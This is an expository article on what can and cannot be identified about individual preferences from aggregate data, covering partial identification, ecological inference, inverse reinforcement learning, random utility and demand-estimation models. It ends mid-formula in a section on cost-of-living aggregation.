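# Inferring individual preferences from group behavior: what can and cannot be identified

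## What it means to recover a preference from behavior

Inferring individual preferences from group behavior means working out what individuals want from records of what many people did. Often the records are only totals, such as votes per candidate, sales per product, or the share of raters who liked an answer. Economists, political scientists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers all face this problem, and their first question is how much they could learn from an unlimited number of such records.

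Suppose 60% of a town's 1,000 adults use the public library and 50% use the swimming pool. The two figures come from separate counts, so nobody knows who appears in both. At most 500 adults can use both, since only 500 use the pool. The overlap is smallest if all 400 adults who don't use the library use the pool, which leaves 100 pool users who must also use the library. The share using both can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50%. In general, if a fraction a of a population does one thing and a fraction b does another, the fraction doing both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

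If the overlap is 10%, every adult in the town uses at least one of the two places and few use both, as if the two were substitutes. In a town where the overlap is 50%, every swimmer also uses the library, and 40% of the adults use neither. Both towns produce the same two totals, so they are *observationally equivalent*, which means that no amount of this kind of data could distinguish them. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. The overlap is not identified. Its *identified set*, all the values that fit the data and the assumptions, runs from 10% to 50%. The overlap is *partially identified* because this set contains more than one value but excludes others.

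Polling more people would locate the two ends of the interval more precisely but leave them 40 points apart. If the 60% came from a poll of 100 people, its standard error would be about five percentage points; with 10,000 people, it would be half a point. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2006) separates the two problems: statistical inference deals with samples of limited size, and identification with what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. He considers identification "the more fundamental problem of the social sciences". It also comes first because, as Lewbel (2018) explains in *The Identification Zoo*, there is no hope of an estimator that converges on a quantity's true value if the quantity is not identified.

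If the town had asked each adult about both places, the overlap would be identified even though people's behavior was the same. An assumption can also identify it. If library use and pool use are statistically independent, the overlap is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, but the two totals cannot confirm independence. A weaker assumption, that library users are at least as likely to swim as other people are, narrows the interval to between 30% and 50%. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. He recommends starting from the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time, so that people who disagree about the conclusion can see which assumption they disagree about.

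### Bounds from group totals

Political scientists call the town's problem *ecological inference*, which means learning about individuals from totals for the places where they live. It commonly arises from the secret ballot. Officials publish each precinct's vote totals, and the census gives its racial composition, but nobody records how each racial group voted. With two groups, let x be the first group's share of a precinct's voters, and let p and q be the unknown shares of the first and second groups that voted for a candidate. The candidate's total share is then y = px + q(1 − x), which is one equation with two unknowns. Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* that adding precincts does not help, because each new precinct adds one equation and two more unknowns.

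How much the totals rule out depends on the case. Cho and Manski reproduce the example with which Duncan and Davis introduced such bounds in 1953. Of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Anywhere from none to all of the nonwhite women could have worked in domestic service, so for this group the bounds run from 0 to 100% and the totals rule nothing out. But there were too few nonwhite women to fill all the domestic jobs, so at least 6,073 white women must have held one. The share of white women in domestic service was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, which is precise enough for some purposes.

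Researchers who want a single number have to assume more. The usual method plots a candidate's vote share against a group's share of the population, place by place, and extends the fitted line to an imaginary place where everyone belongs to the group. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that this method can fail badly, using the vote for George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for US president in 1968. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes. In North Carolina they gave him more, so the fitted line would suggest that Black voters favored him. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, 0.3% of the Black respondents who had voted said they had voted for Wallace. The two states differed because white support for Wallace in North Carolina was higher where more Black people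 lived.

Such an error would not arise if, among places with the same observed characteristics, a group's average behavior did not vary with the group's share of the population or with the size of the place. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove that this condition identifies the group's overall average. It does not identify the group's average in any one place, except in special cases such as a precinct where everybody belongs to the group. They also tried the methods on data where the true answer was known. All of them tended to overestimate how far apart racial groups vote and to underestimate split-ticket voting, in which a person backs different parties for different offices. Split-ticket voting is another case of the library-and-pool question, with known totals for two choices and an unknown overlap, so the second error matters for anyone who hopes that a good regression will recover the overlap.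 *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) offers a middle course when the plain bounds are too wide. It assumes only the direction of certain associations, not their size, as the assumption about swimmers did above.

### Four different things to learn

The overlap is a fact about behavior, but people who study preferences usually want to learn something more, such as a particular person's preference, the distribution of preferences, the population's average utility, or a ranking of policies by welfare. People often confuse these, but data that determine one may not determine the others.

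Suppose a town can afford to keep only its library or its pool, and an anonymous survey finds that 600 of the 1,000 adults would rather keep the library. If the answers are honest, they identify the *preference distribution*, which is the share of the population that holds each possible preference, but not which person holds which. If two residents, Anna and Ben, disagree, swapping their preferences leaves every share unchanged. A town where Anna favors the library is therefore observationally equivalent to one where she favors the pool, however many anonymous answers one collects. The survey would identify Anna's preference only if the result were unanimous. Here it supports at most a 60% chance that she favors the library, and even that treats her as a random draw from the town.

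Calculating average utility requires knowing how strongly people prefer one option to another. A *utility function* describes numerically what a person wants; machine-learning researchers call it a *reward function*. If each of the 600 would gain one unit of utility from keeping the library instead of the pool and each of the 400 would lose one, the average gain is 0.2. If each of the 400 would lose two units, the average is −0.2, but the survey result is the same. A single choice provides even less information than a full ranking because, as Manski notes, it shows only that the person likes the chosen option at least as well as each alternative, not how the person ranks the alternatives against each other. Averaging also requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale, and no record of each person's own choices provides one.

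A welfare ranking can be easier to obtain than an average. If all 1,000 adults preferred the library, keeping it would be better on any scale. More often the ranking is harder, because it depends on outcomes under policies that nobody has tried. Manski considers a planner who wants the policy with the highest average outcome but can only put bounds on the averages. If the average is between 2 and 4 under policy X and between 5 and 6 under policy Y, the planner should choose Y. If the average under Y is instead between 3 and 6, the intervals overlap and the planner cannot rank the two from the evidence. Transfers between people add a difficulty because they can shift market prices. *The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 1999) cites a paradox due to Wassily Leontief, in which a gift moves prices so much that the giver ends up better off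 and the recipient worse off, so one needs the utility functions to know whom a transfer helps.

### One person observed alone

Preferences are easier to recover from the behavior of a single person, at least in the ideal case. A *demand function* lists what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) set out conditions under which a complete demand function determines the preferences behind it. As Chiappori and colleagues explain, every bundle of goods is the person's choice at some prices, and at the chosen bundle the rate at which the person is willing to trade one good for another equals the ratio of their prices. For example, if a loaf of bread costs twice as much as a pint of milk, someone who buys three loaves and six pints would, at that point, just be willing to give up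 two pints for another loaf. Knowing these rates for every bundle is enough to work out the person's whole ranking of bundles.

Purchases reveal only how a person ranks bundles. If one utility function fits the purchases, so does any other that puts the bundles in the same order, such as its square when all its values are positive. Nobody observes a complete demand function, only a finite number of purchases. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) shows that if a person prefers one of two bundles to the other, a long enough record of sufficiently varied purchases will reveal which. But a record of any fixed length leaves some pairs undecided.

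Real people also choose differently on different days. The usual model for this is the *logit choice rule*, under which the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the utility difference. With two options it is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(library) / P(pool) = exp(u(library) − u(pool)).

If the library is worth one unit more to Anna than the pool, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and she chooses the library 73% of the time. The rule also works backwards. If she chooses the library 60% of the time, the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4. Adding the same amount to both utilities leaves the odds unchanged, so only the difference is identified. The rule gives strengths of preference, where the demand function gave only a ranking, because it assumes that how often Anna departs from her usual choice measures how much she cares.

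*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function an agent pursues from its observed behavior. The agent acts repeatedly, and each action brings an immediate reward and affects the next situation, or state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy (a rule for acting in every state) is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's introduction to the method, *Learning from humans*, points out. Under that reward, all policies earn the same total.

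Setting the zero reward aside does not remove the difficulty. Suppose Anna walks along the river to a café every morning. She may enjoy the river, or she may put up with it for the coffee. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how large this ambiguity is for an agent that follows the logit rule, with the value of future states counted into the utility of each action. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, λ the amount of randomness in the agent's choices, and γ the weight the agent gives to the next period. Then pick any function v at all, to stand for how much each state is worth to the agent. The reward

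f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behavior. With three states and two actions, a reward function consists of six numbers, but the behavior supplies only three, one probability per state, so three stay free. No estimator can choose among these rewards, because they all generate the same data, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also emphasizes.

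This ambiguity doesn't matter if Anna keeps taking the same walk, since one can predict her by copying what she did yesterday. It matters once the café moves to the other side of town, but observing her after the move can also help resolve it. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be identified, up to an added constant, by observing behavior under it in two suitably different environments, or with two suitably different weights on the future. Not every difference is enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Unlimited teaching in one yields a reward that works in both, while unlimited teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures when the agent changes environments.

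The observer does best when they can design the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person in each state can either stay or leave for a fixed reference state, and the observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. Whether the person stays shows whether the state's own reward is above or below a threshold. By changing the bonus to halve the remaining range each time, the observer can quickly locate the reward, again up to a constant. This guarantee disappears when somebody else picks the tasks, because the same task may repeat forever. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first environment-selection methods with a guarantee on how many demonstrations are enough to learn a reward that carries over to new settings. Full identification may not be necessary for this, since *Dynamic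 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that rewards can carry over without it if the environments differ enough. All these results assume that the observer knows how actions follow from rewards, so they do not address how rationally a person pursues what they want.

### What a group adds

The single-person results rely on repeated observations of the same person's choices, whereas pooled records combine choices by different people. Suppose 60% of the choices in a town of 1,000 people favor the library. The residents may all have the same preferences, each with a 60% chance of choosing the library, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.4 in a logit rule. Or 600 residents may always choose the library and 400 may never choose it. Both towns give the same total, and a logit rule fitted to that total would misdescribe every resident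 of the second town.

People in groups also affect each other. If Anna goes to the library because her friends go, her visits reflect their behavior as well as her taste for books. But friends may also behave alike because they were already similar, or because they all live next door to the library. Manski stresses that observing group behavior is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

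Influence becomes strategic when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The standard prediction for such situations is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose between the library and the pool on Saturday. Each gets half a unit of utility from being at the pool, none from being at the library, and one unit from the other's company. Both going to the pool is an equilibrium. So is both going to the library, since whoever left for the pool alone would lose one unit and gain only half. An observer who sees them at the library every week and assumes that each chooses without regard to the other will wrongly conclude that both prefer the library.

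## From choice frequencies to the distribution of preferences

If nobody influences anybody else, the remaining obstacle is that the records mix people with different tastes. An observer can learn more about the mixture by watching people choose from several different sets of options. The *random utility model*, which goes back to work by Block and Marschak around 1960, is the standard description of such data. Each person has a ranking of all the options and, from any *menu* (a set of options on offer), picks the one they rank highest. The observer knows what share of the population picks each option from each menu, and wants to know the preference distribution. If ν(π) is the share of people who hold ranking π, the link between the two is

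share choosing x from menu A = sum of ν(π) over all rankings π that put x first in A.

The observer doesn't know who chose what, and so can't link a person's choices from different menus. As with the 60% of choices that favored the library, the shares would look the same if everyone were equally fickle. Lin (2026) notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the model allows both interpretations, but what follows assumes that people's rankings are settled and differ from person to person.

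### Two populations that make the same choices

Suppose the options for a free Saturday are the aquarium (a), the beach (b), the cinema (c) and the dance hall (d). In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d. Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses it to show that complete choice data can fail to identify the preference distribution.

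Eleven menus contain at least two options. On the four that include both a and b, half of each population picks a and half picks b. Six include only one of a and b, and everyone picks that one. On the last menu, {c, d}, half of each population picks c and half picks d. The two populations are therefore observationally equivalent, although they share no ranking.

Choice shares don't determine how preferences over one pair relate to preferences over another. Half of each population prefers the aquarium to the beach, and half prefers the cinema to the dance hall. In the first population, the people who prefer the aquarium also prefer the cinema, while in the second they prefer the dance hall. As with the library and the pool, the observer knows the two totals but not their overlap. Any blend of the two populations fits the data equally well, so the share of people who prefer both the aquarium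 to the beach and the cinema to the dance hall could be anything from 0 to 50%. A cinema owner deciding whether to advertise at the aquarium would need to know this share.

### Why three options are few enough

With three options there are six possible rankings, and since their shares add up to one, there are five unknowns. Each of the three pairs supplies one independent share and the full menu supplies two, which also makes five. With four options there are 24 rankings and so 23 unknowns. The six pairs supply six shares, the four triples eight and the full menu three. That makes 17, which is six too few. (People who rate AI answers only two at a time supply only the pairs, which is too little even for three answers.)

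Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but with three options one can write the solution down. Anyone who picks b from {b, c} ranks b above c. If the same person would not pick b from {a, b, c}, then a must come first, and the ranking is a, b, c. Hence

ν(a, b, c) = share picking b from {b, c} − share picking b from {a, b, c}.

The other five rankings work the same way.

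With four options, such subtractions isolate only groups of rankings. They give the share of people who rank a first and b second, and the share who put a and b on top in either order, followed by c and then d. They don't show how the order at the top is related to the order at the bottom. Turansick represents each ranking as a path through a network whose nodes are the sets of remaining options. The path starts with all the options and drops the best remaining one at each step. The choice data give the share of people on each link. In Fishburn's example, two links lead into the node {c, d} and two lead out, each carrying half the population, and the data don't determine which outgoing link the people from either incoming link take.

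Turansick proves that uniqueness fails only in this way. A different distribution of preferences fits the same choice data exactly when two of the rankings that people hold have the same group of options on top and the same group at the bottom, but order the options differently within both groups. This is common, and with four or more options it always happens if every possible ranking has at least a few adherents. Learning only which rankings occur is no easier, since complete choice data identify the list of rankings only when they identify the whole distribution.

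One remedy is to allow fewer rankings. Apesteguia and colleagues (2017) assume that the options have a known order, and that people can be lined up so that preferences between any two options switch at most once along the line, always from the earlier option to the later one. Suppose the order is a, b, c, d. Then the people who prefer a to b and the people who prefer c to d stand at the same end of the line. Each group is half of the population, so the two groups contain the same people, and the population must be Fishburn's first. If the assumed order is a, b, d, c, the same reasoning leads to his second population. The choice shares are compatible with both populations, so only the assumption distinguishes them. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) repeats a warning that Koopmans and Reiersøl gave in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity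 of interest identifiable.

### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

Another remedy is to offer lotteries. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the preference distribution if everyone maximizes expected utility, which means valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. With prizes of $0, $50 and $100, we can set the utility of $0 to zero and that of $100 to one, so people differ only in the utility they assign to $50. Someone who assigns it 0.7 will give up a certain $50 for a chance at $100 only if the chance is above 70%. If 30% of people take the gamble when the chance is 60%, then 30% assign $50 a utility below 0.6, and we can find the whole distribution by varying the chance.

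With more prizes, the observer has to learn the joint distribution of the intermediate prizes' utilities. The proof in Lin uses choices between a fixed lottery and others close to it. These choices reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of these sums determine the joint distribution.

Choices between lotteries can distinguish the two populations in Fishburn's example. Suppose each person chooses a plan before a coin toss, with either the aquarium or the beach for heads and either the cinema or the dance hall for tails. Everyone in the first population chooses either the aquarium and the cinema or the beach and the dance hall, while everyone in the second chooses either the aquarium and the dance hall or the beach and the cinema. One choice from these four plans reveals two preferences of the same person. In *Random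 Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) traces this to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which of them a person prefers.

Real people often violate the axiom. In one form of the Allais paradox, they prefer a certain prize to a risky larger one, but switch to the larger one when the chances of winning both shrink in the same proportion. It is therefore worth knowing how far one can relax expected utility before identification fails. Lin's 2026 results, for prizes of money and people who always prefer a better chance of more, place the boundary in an odd spot:

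- *Disappointment aversion* adds one number to expected utility, for how differently a person weighs outcomes better and worse than the lottery's overall value. The distribution remains identified.
- *Weighted expected utility* gives every prize a second number, which inflates or deflates its probability. The distribution is identified with three prizes but not with four or more.
- *Betweenness* requires only that a random mixture of two lotteries rank between them. Identification fails even with three prizes.

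The counterexample for betweenness takes two people who agree on which lotteries are better than the middle prize and which are worse, but rank the lotteries within each group differently. Swapping their rankings of the worse lotteries produces two new people and leaves every choice share unchanged, as in Fishburn's example. The number of parameters doesn't explain why the distribution of preferences is identified in some models and not in others. Lin points to random maxmin expected utility, a model of choice under ambiguity in which preferences have infinitely many parameters and their distribution is still identified.

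Group data are also a poor test of expected utility. In 2020 Lin constructed a population in which everybody violates the theory, but in directions so evenly spread that the violations cancel out. The construction allows people to rank the prizes differently. Its choice shares are identical to those of a population of expected-utility maximizers. If the shares violate the theory, someone in the population must violate it too, but even when they are consistent with it, it is possible that no one follows it. Recording the same people's choices across menus would distinguish the two populations. With such records for every combination of menus, the preference distribution is identified whatever the preferences are. For weighted utility with three prizes, it is enough to record each person's choices from three pairs of lotteries at a time.

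### When people weigh known features differently

Few everyday choices involve lotteries with known odds, but options do have features that vary, such as price, size or opening hours. The *random-coefficients logit*, or mixed logit, assumes that everyone sees the same features and weighs them differently. Person i's utility from option j is

u(i, j) = β(i) · x(j) + ε(i, j),

where x(j) lists the option's features, β(i) lists the weights the person puts on them, and ε is random noise of the kind that produces the logit rule. The share choosing j is then the average, over everyone's weights, of the logit probability exp(β · x(j)) / Σ exp(β · x(k)), where the sum runs over all the options k on the menu. The unknown is the distribution of β.

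Suppose a quarter of the residents in each of two towns use the library when it has no evening hours. In the first town, each evening hour triples every resident's odds of going. In the second, each evening hour multiplies the odds by nine for half the residents and has no effect on the rest.

| Evening hours | Share going, same tastes | Share going, mixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
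| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
| 3 | 90% | 62% |

An observer with data for only zero hours and one hour cannot distinguish the towns. They differ clearly at two hours, because nearly all the enthusiasts in the second town have already responded and the other half of the town never will.

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that the distribution of weights is identified without assuming a particular shape for it, such as a bell curve. The result requires that the noise has the logit form, that the weights are independent of the features on offer, and that no feature is a product or other interaction of the others. The features need to vary only locally, which in the library example means continuously over some short range of hours. One of the two proofs recovers the distribution's moments (the average weight, the average squared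 weight and so on) from how choice shares respond to small changes in features. That proof therefore also requires that the moments determine the distribution completely, as they do whenever the weights have a bounded range.

In the two towns, the slope of the share near zero hours depends on the average weight, which is the same in both. The curvature depends on the average squared weight, which is twice as large in the mixed town. A tenth of an hour of variation is therefore enough in principle to tell the towns apart. But the shares at a tenth of an hour are 27.12% and 27.17%, and getting a standard error as small as that gap would require surveying about 660,000 people. So features need to vary widely in practice, although the theorem does not require it. Larger samples also improve precision only slowly. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, under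 the conditions of Fox and colleagues, no regular estimator of the share of people whose weight lies below a given value can attain the usual rate, at which quadrupling the sample halves the error.

Small variation suffices in theory because of the logit formula. Iaria and Wang (2024), in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, explain that the formula makes choice shares so smooth that their values over any short range determine them everywhere, much as a few points determine a parabola. They prove this for any distribution of weights, and for bell-shaped noise as well as logit noise. Without such smoothness, identification usually requires features that range over all possible values. If hours vary only from zero to three, for instance, a resident who would come at five hours looks the same as one who would never come. Some features cannot vary without limit, since prices, for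 example, cannot be negative. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) shows that features with limited or even discrete values can suffice if the distribution of weights is restricted further.

Weights must also be independent of features. This fails if councils keep libraries open late where residents like to read in the evening, and comparing towns then mixes the effect of the hours with differences in taste. The ban on interactions is awkward because McFadden and Train rely on interactions to show that a mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model. Iaria and Wang show that one can drop the ban if demand is already known over a suitable range.

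### Tastes from market shares

Companies and regulators often have only each product's market share. (Total quantities, when people buy different amounts of many goods, raise separate questions.) In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) used such data to estimate demand for essentially every car model sold in the United States over twenty years. A separate demand equation for every product would have been hopeless, since 100 products have 10,000 elasticities, which measure how each product's sales respond to each price. Berry and colleagues instead described cars by their features and buyers by the weights they put on them. They added a term ξ(j) for qualities, such as styling, that buyers can see and researchers cannot:

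u(i, j) = β(i) · x(j) − α(i) p(j) + ξ(j) + ε(i, j),

where p(j) is the price and α(i) the buyer's sensitivity to it.

Market shares contain information about differences in taste because they reflect which products people switch to when prices change. Suppose a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have equal market shares, and the price of a BMW rises. A model in which all buyers put the same weights on the features predicts that the Yugo and the Mercedes gain equally many customers. But people who give up a BMW probably like large cars and will tend to buy another large car. How strongly similar cars compete therefore shows how much tastes vary.

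The estimation starts with a trial distribution of tastes. A computer then finds the average utilities of the cars that make the predicted shares equal the observed ones. If everyone had the same weights, this step would be a single formula. A car that 10% of households buy, when 50% buy no car, would have an average utility of ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, relative to not buying. Subtracting the part that price and observed features explain leaves ξ for each car. The researchers then choose the taste distribution for which the recovered ξ are unrelated to certain other variables, called *instruments*.

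Instruments are necessary because sellers know the quality of their products when they set prices. Suppose only one car is for sale, and buyers lose one unit of utility for every unit of price. At a price of 1 and a ξ of 0, the car's utility relative to not buying is −1 and 27% of people buy it. The maker then improves the styling, which adds 1.5 to ξ, and raises the price to 2. Utility rises to −0.5 and the share to 38%. A researcher who can't see the styling would conclude that people like paying more. If the price had risen to 2 because steel became more expensive, with the styling unchanged, the share would have fallen to 12%, and the researcher could have inferred the true sensitivity to price. The cost of steel works as an instrument because it changes the price without changing ξ. This is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that a variable affects one part of the model but not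 another, so that its variation can be used to separate the two. The assumption would fail if the maker also switched to a cheaper, uglier body when steel became expensive.

Berry and colleagues used the observed features of cars as instruments, including those of competing models, because close competition lowers prices. This requires observed features to be unrelated to unobserved quality, which they call a strong assumption. If makers of powerful cars also style them better, the estimates are biased.

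Randomizing prices across many markets would remove the link between price and quality, but on its own it would give only the markets' average response to price. According to *Abduction and the Demand Curve*, this average equals each market's own demand curve only if price and the unobserved state of demand have separate, additive effects, which they don't in standard choice models. Unless we infer a market's unobserved demand from its shares, even the effect of a price change there is only partially identified.

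*Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* (Berry and Haile, 2014) gives conditions under which market-level data identify demand without assuming a particular formula for tastes or noise. The main requirement, as their review *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets* (2016) explains, is to have instruments for both prices and quantities. Quantities need them because solving for one product's ξ requires all the products' shares, which themselves depend on ξ. Berry and Haile (2022) show in *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* that instruments for prices can be enough when records link buyers' characteristics to their choices. Within a single market everyone faces the same prices and the same ξ, so differences between the choices of, say, large and small families cannot come from differences in either.

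Demand functions give the market shares at each combination of prices and features, which is enough to work out how a price change affects buyers' total welfare. Finding out how the gains and losses are spread across people also requires the distribution of tastes, because one has to follow each type of buyer from the old prices to the new. *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (2022) makes this possible by identifying the distribution of the weights that represent those tastes. The distribution also helps to predict the effects of a new product, or of a merger that raises prices above any level yet observed.

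*Identifying the Distribution of Random Coefficients in BLP Demand Models* (Wang, 2020) shows that two different sets of prices can be enough to identify the distribution of preferences. The result assumes that the noise is logit, that demand is already known over some range of average utilities, that people differ only in their sensitivity to price and their liking for each product, and that price sensitivity is independent of which products a person likes. At any one set of prices, the data give the distribution of how much people like each product minus how much its price bothers them. Comparing the two sets of prices can separate these tastes if they are independent. Otherwise, the comparison may not reveal whether the people who love a product are also the ones who mind its price least.

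## From a group's total purchases to its members' preferences

Market shares describe car sales well because a household usually buys one car or none. But people buy food, fuel and clothing in varying amounts, and a statistician may know only how much of each good a town buys in total at given prices. A person's complete demand function determines their preferences. Economists have often treated a whole country's demand as if it came from one person, the *representative consumer*, but this works only under strict conditions.

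### When total demand looks like one person's

Suppose Anna spends 30 cents of any extra dollar on food and Ben spends 50 cents. If $100 moves from Anna to Ben, together they spend $20 more on food, even though prices and their combined income haven't changed. Total demand therefore depends on who has the money. Antonelli showed in 1886 that this dependence disappears only when everyone divides an extra dollar among the goods in the same way, however rich or poor they are. Gorman returned to the question in the 1950s. Under this condition, total demand is also what a single utility-maximizing consumer would buy. But Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) point out in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* that household surveys give strong evidence against the condition.

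A weaker version lets total demand depend on a summary of how incomes are distributed. Suppose that, at given prices, everyone spends a share a + b ln(income) of their income on food, with the same a and b. The group as a whole then spends the same share on food as one imaginary person whose log income is the average of everyone's log incomes, weighted by income. For two people with incomes of $10,000 and $30,000, this person earns about $22,800, more than the average of $20,000. The formula is a more realistic description of how spending changes as people get richer, but it still assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it can't be used to find out how tastes differ.

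Even when a representative consumer exists, its welfare can be a poor guide to anybody else's. Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples, by Jerison and by Dow and Werlang, in which a reform benefits the representative consumer and harms every real one. Suppose that prices change and the town buys something new although it could still afford its old total purchases. Its representative consumer must then be better off. At least one resident must also still be able to afford their own old purchases, but others may lose without compensation. Over a series of such changes, Anna and Ben may each gain a little in one step and lose more in another. Both then end up worse off, although the representative consumer has gained at every step.

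### Almost any total demand is possible

Individual demand follows strict rules. If bread becomes more expensive and a person receives just enough money to afford their old purchases, they won't buy more bread. With such compensation, a small rise in the price of bread also changes their demand for milk by as much as an equal rise in the price of milk changes their demand for bread. Economists call this second rule *Slutsky symmetry*. In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked which of these rules also hold for the total demand of many people.

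A group's total *excess demand* is what its members want to have minus what they already own. It has some obvious properties: it changes smoothly with prices if each person's does, it stays the same if all prices double, and the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell. Sonnenschein conjectured that in a large economy it need not have any others. Rolf Mantel proved this in 1974 for economies with at least twice as many people as goods, and Gérard Debreu soon reduced the requirement to at least as many people as goods. The result, called the *Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem*, is that over any range of prices that stays away from zero, every function with the obvious properties is the total excess demand of some group of rational people.

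A short proof by Chiappori and Ekeland shows why. If we multiply one person's excess demand, at each set of prices, by any positive number that varies smoothly with relative prices, we get the excess demand of another possible rational person. So even if the direction of a person's trade is fixed, we can choose its size separately at every price. Suppose there are two goods, and Anna always wants to sell milk for bread while Ben always wants to sell bread for milk. By adjusting the sizes of their trades, we can make their net demand for bread rise, fall or zigzag as its price goes up. With three goods, the budget constraint leaves a plane of possible trades. Three people are enough to produce any total in that plane if their trades point in well-separated directions, like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. Each further good adds a dimension and requires one more person.

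The proof also implies that a group's total purchases do not determine who would gain from a change in prices. Within wide limits, we can decide in advance how each person ranks different sets of prices, and then choose the sizes of their trades to produce any total we like.

Sonnenschein's question is harder when people have fixed money incomes and the statistician observes total purchases. If Anna must spend exactly $100, we can no longer rescale her purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland solved this case only in the late 1990s, using much more advanced mathematics. They again found that any pattern of total purchases is possible if there are at least as many people as goods, but their proof covers only a small region of prices and especially smooth demand functions.

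Adding people up can also create regularities that no individual has. Some poor families may buy more of a staple food when its price rises, because they can no longer afford anything better. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that total demand can still move against prices. In his simplest case, everyone has the same preferences and higher incomes are always rarer than lower ones. If x(y) is what a person with income y buys of a good and m(y) is the density of people at that income, the average effect of income on demand, weighted by purchases, is

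∫ x(y) x′(y) m(y) dy = −½ ∫ x(y)² m′(y) dy.

The right-hand side is positive whenever m falls with income, even if some people buy less of the good as they get richer. British and French spending surveys suggest that total demand behaves this way. A downward-sloping total demand curve is therefore weak evidence about the individual buyers.

### Learning from prices and endowments

Kenneth Arrow concluded from the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem that rational behavior has, in general, no implications for aggregates. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin objected in 1996 that the theorem is about how total excess demand varies with prices, which nobody observes because excess demand is zero when markets clear. One can, however, observe how market-clearing prices change with people's *endowments*, the goods they own before trading. These observations can contradict the theory, as in the following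 example of a village with two residents, Anna and Ben.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and loaves in the village | 10 and 3 | 3 and 10 |
| Apples and loaves that Anna owns | 5 and 2 | 2 and 5 |
| Prices of an apple and a loaf | $2 and $1 | $1 and $2 |
| Value of what Anna owns | $12 | $12 |

Nobody records what Anna eats, but she can't eat more than three loaves in the first year because the village has only three. If she spends all of her $12, she must eat mostly apples, and that diet would cost at most $10.50 at the second year's prices. So in the second year she could have afforded her first-year diet with money to spare. By the same reasoning, she could also have afforded her second-year diet in the first year. No unchanging utility function can explain both choices, whatever Ben's preferences are.

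Brown and Matzkin derived a full set of such conditions for any finite list of endowments and market-clearing prices. Chiappori, Ekeland, Kübler and Polemarchakis then studied the case where an observer knows the whole relationship between endowments and prices. Chiappori and Ekeland report that this relationship must satisfy equations much like Slutsky's, and that when it does, the observer can generally recover each person's preferences. The method requires knowing each person's endowment. If a few loaves pass from Anna to Ben, total supply stays the same, so prices move only if the two would spend the extra wealth differently. An observer who knows only the village's total endowment cannot see such transfers, and the theory then has no testable implications. Few countries record who owned what before each change in prices, which limits how often this method can replace data on individual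 purchases.

### Averaging the cost of living

When individual endowments are unknown, one can still make progress by restricting preferences. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, assume that preferences are *homothetic*, which means that a person whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. They also hold each person's income fixed as prices change. A homothetic preference has a simple cost-of-living index, the *expenditure function* E(p), which gives the cheapest way to obtain one unit of utility at prices p. If food takes 40% of Anna's budget, a 1% rise in food prices raises her index by about 0.4%. In general, a person with income b buys

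b × ∇ ln E(p),

where ∇ stands for the list of rates at which ln E changes with each price. Adding up everyone's purchases therefore amounts to averaging the logarithms of their indices:

ln E(total) = Σ β(k) ln E(k),
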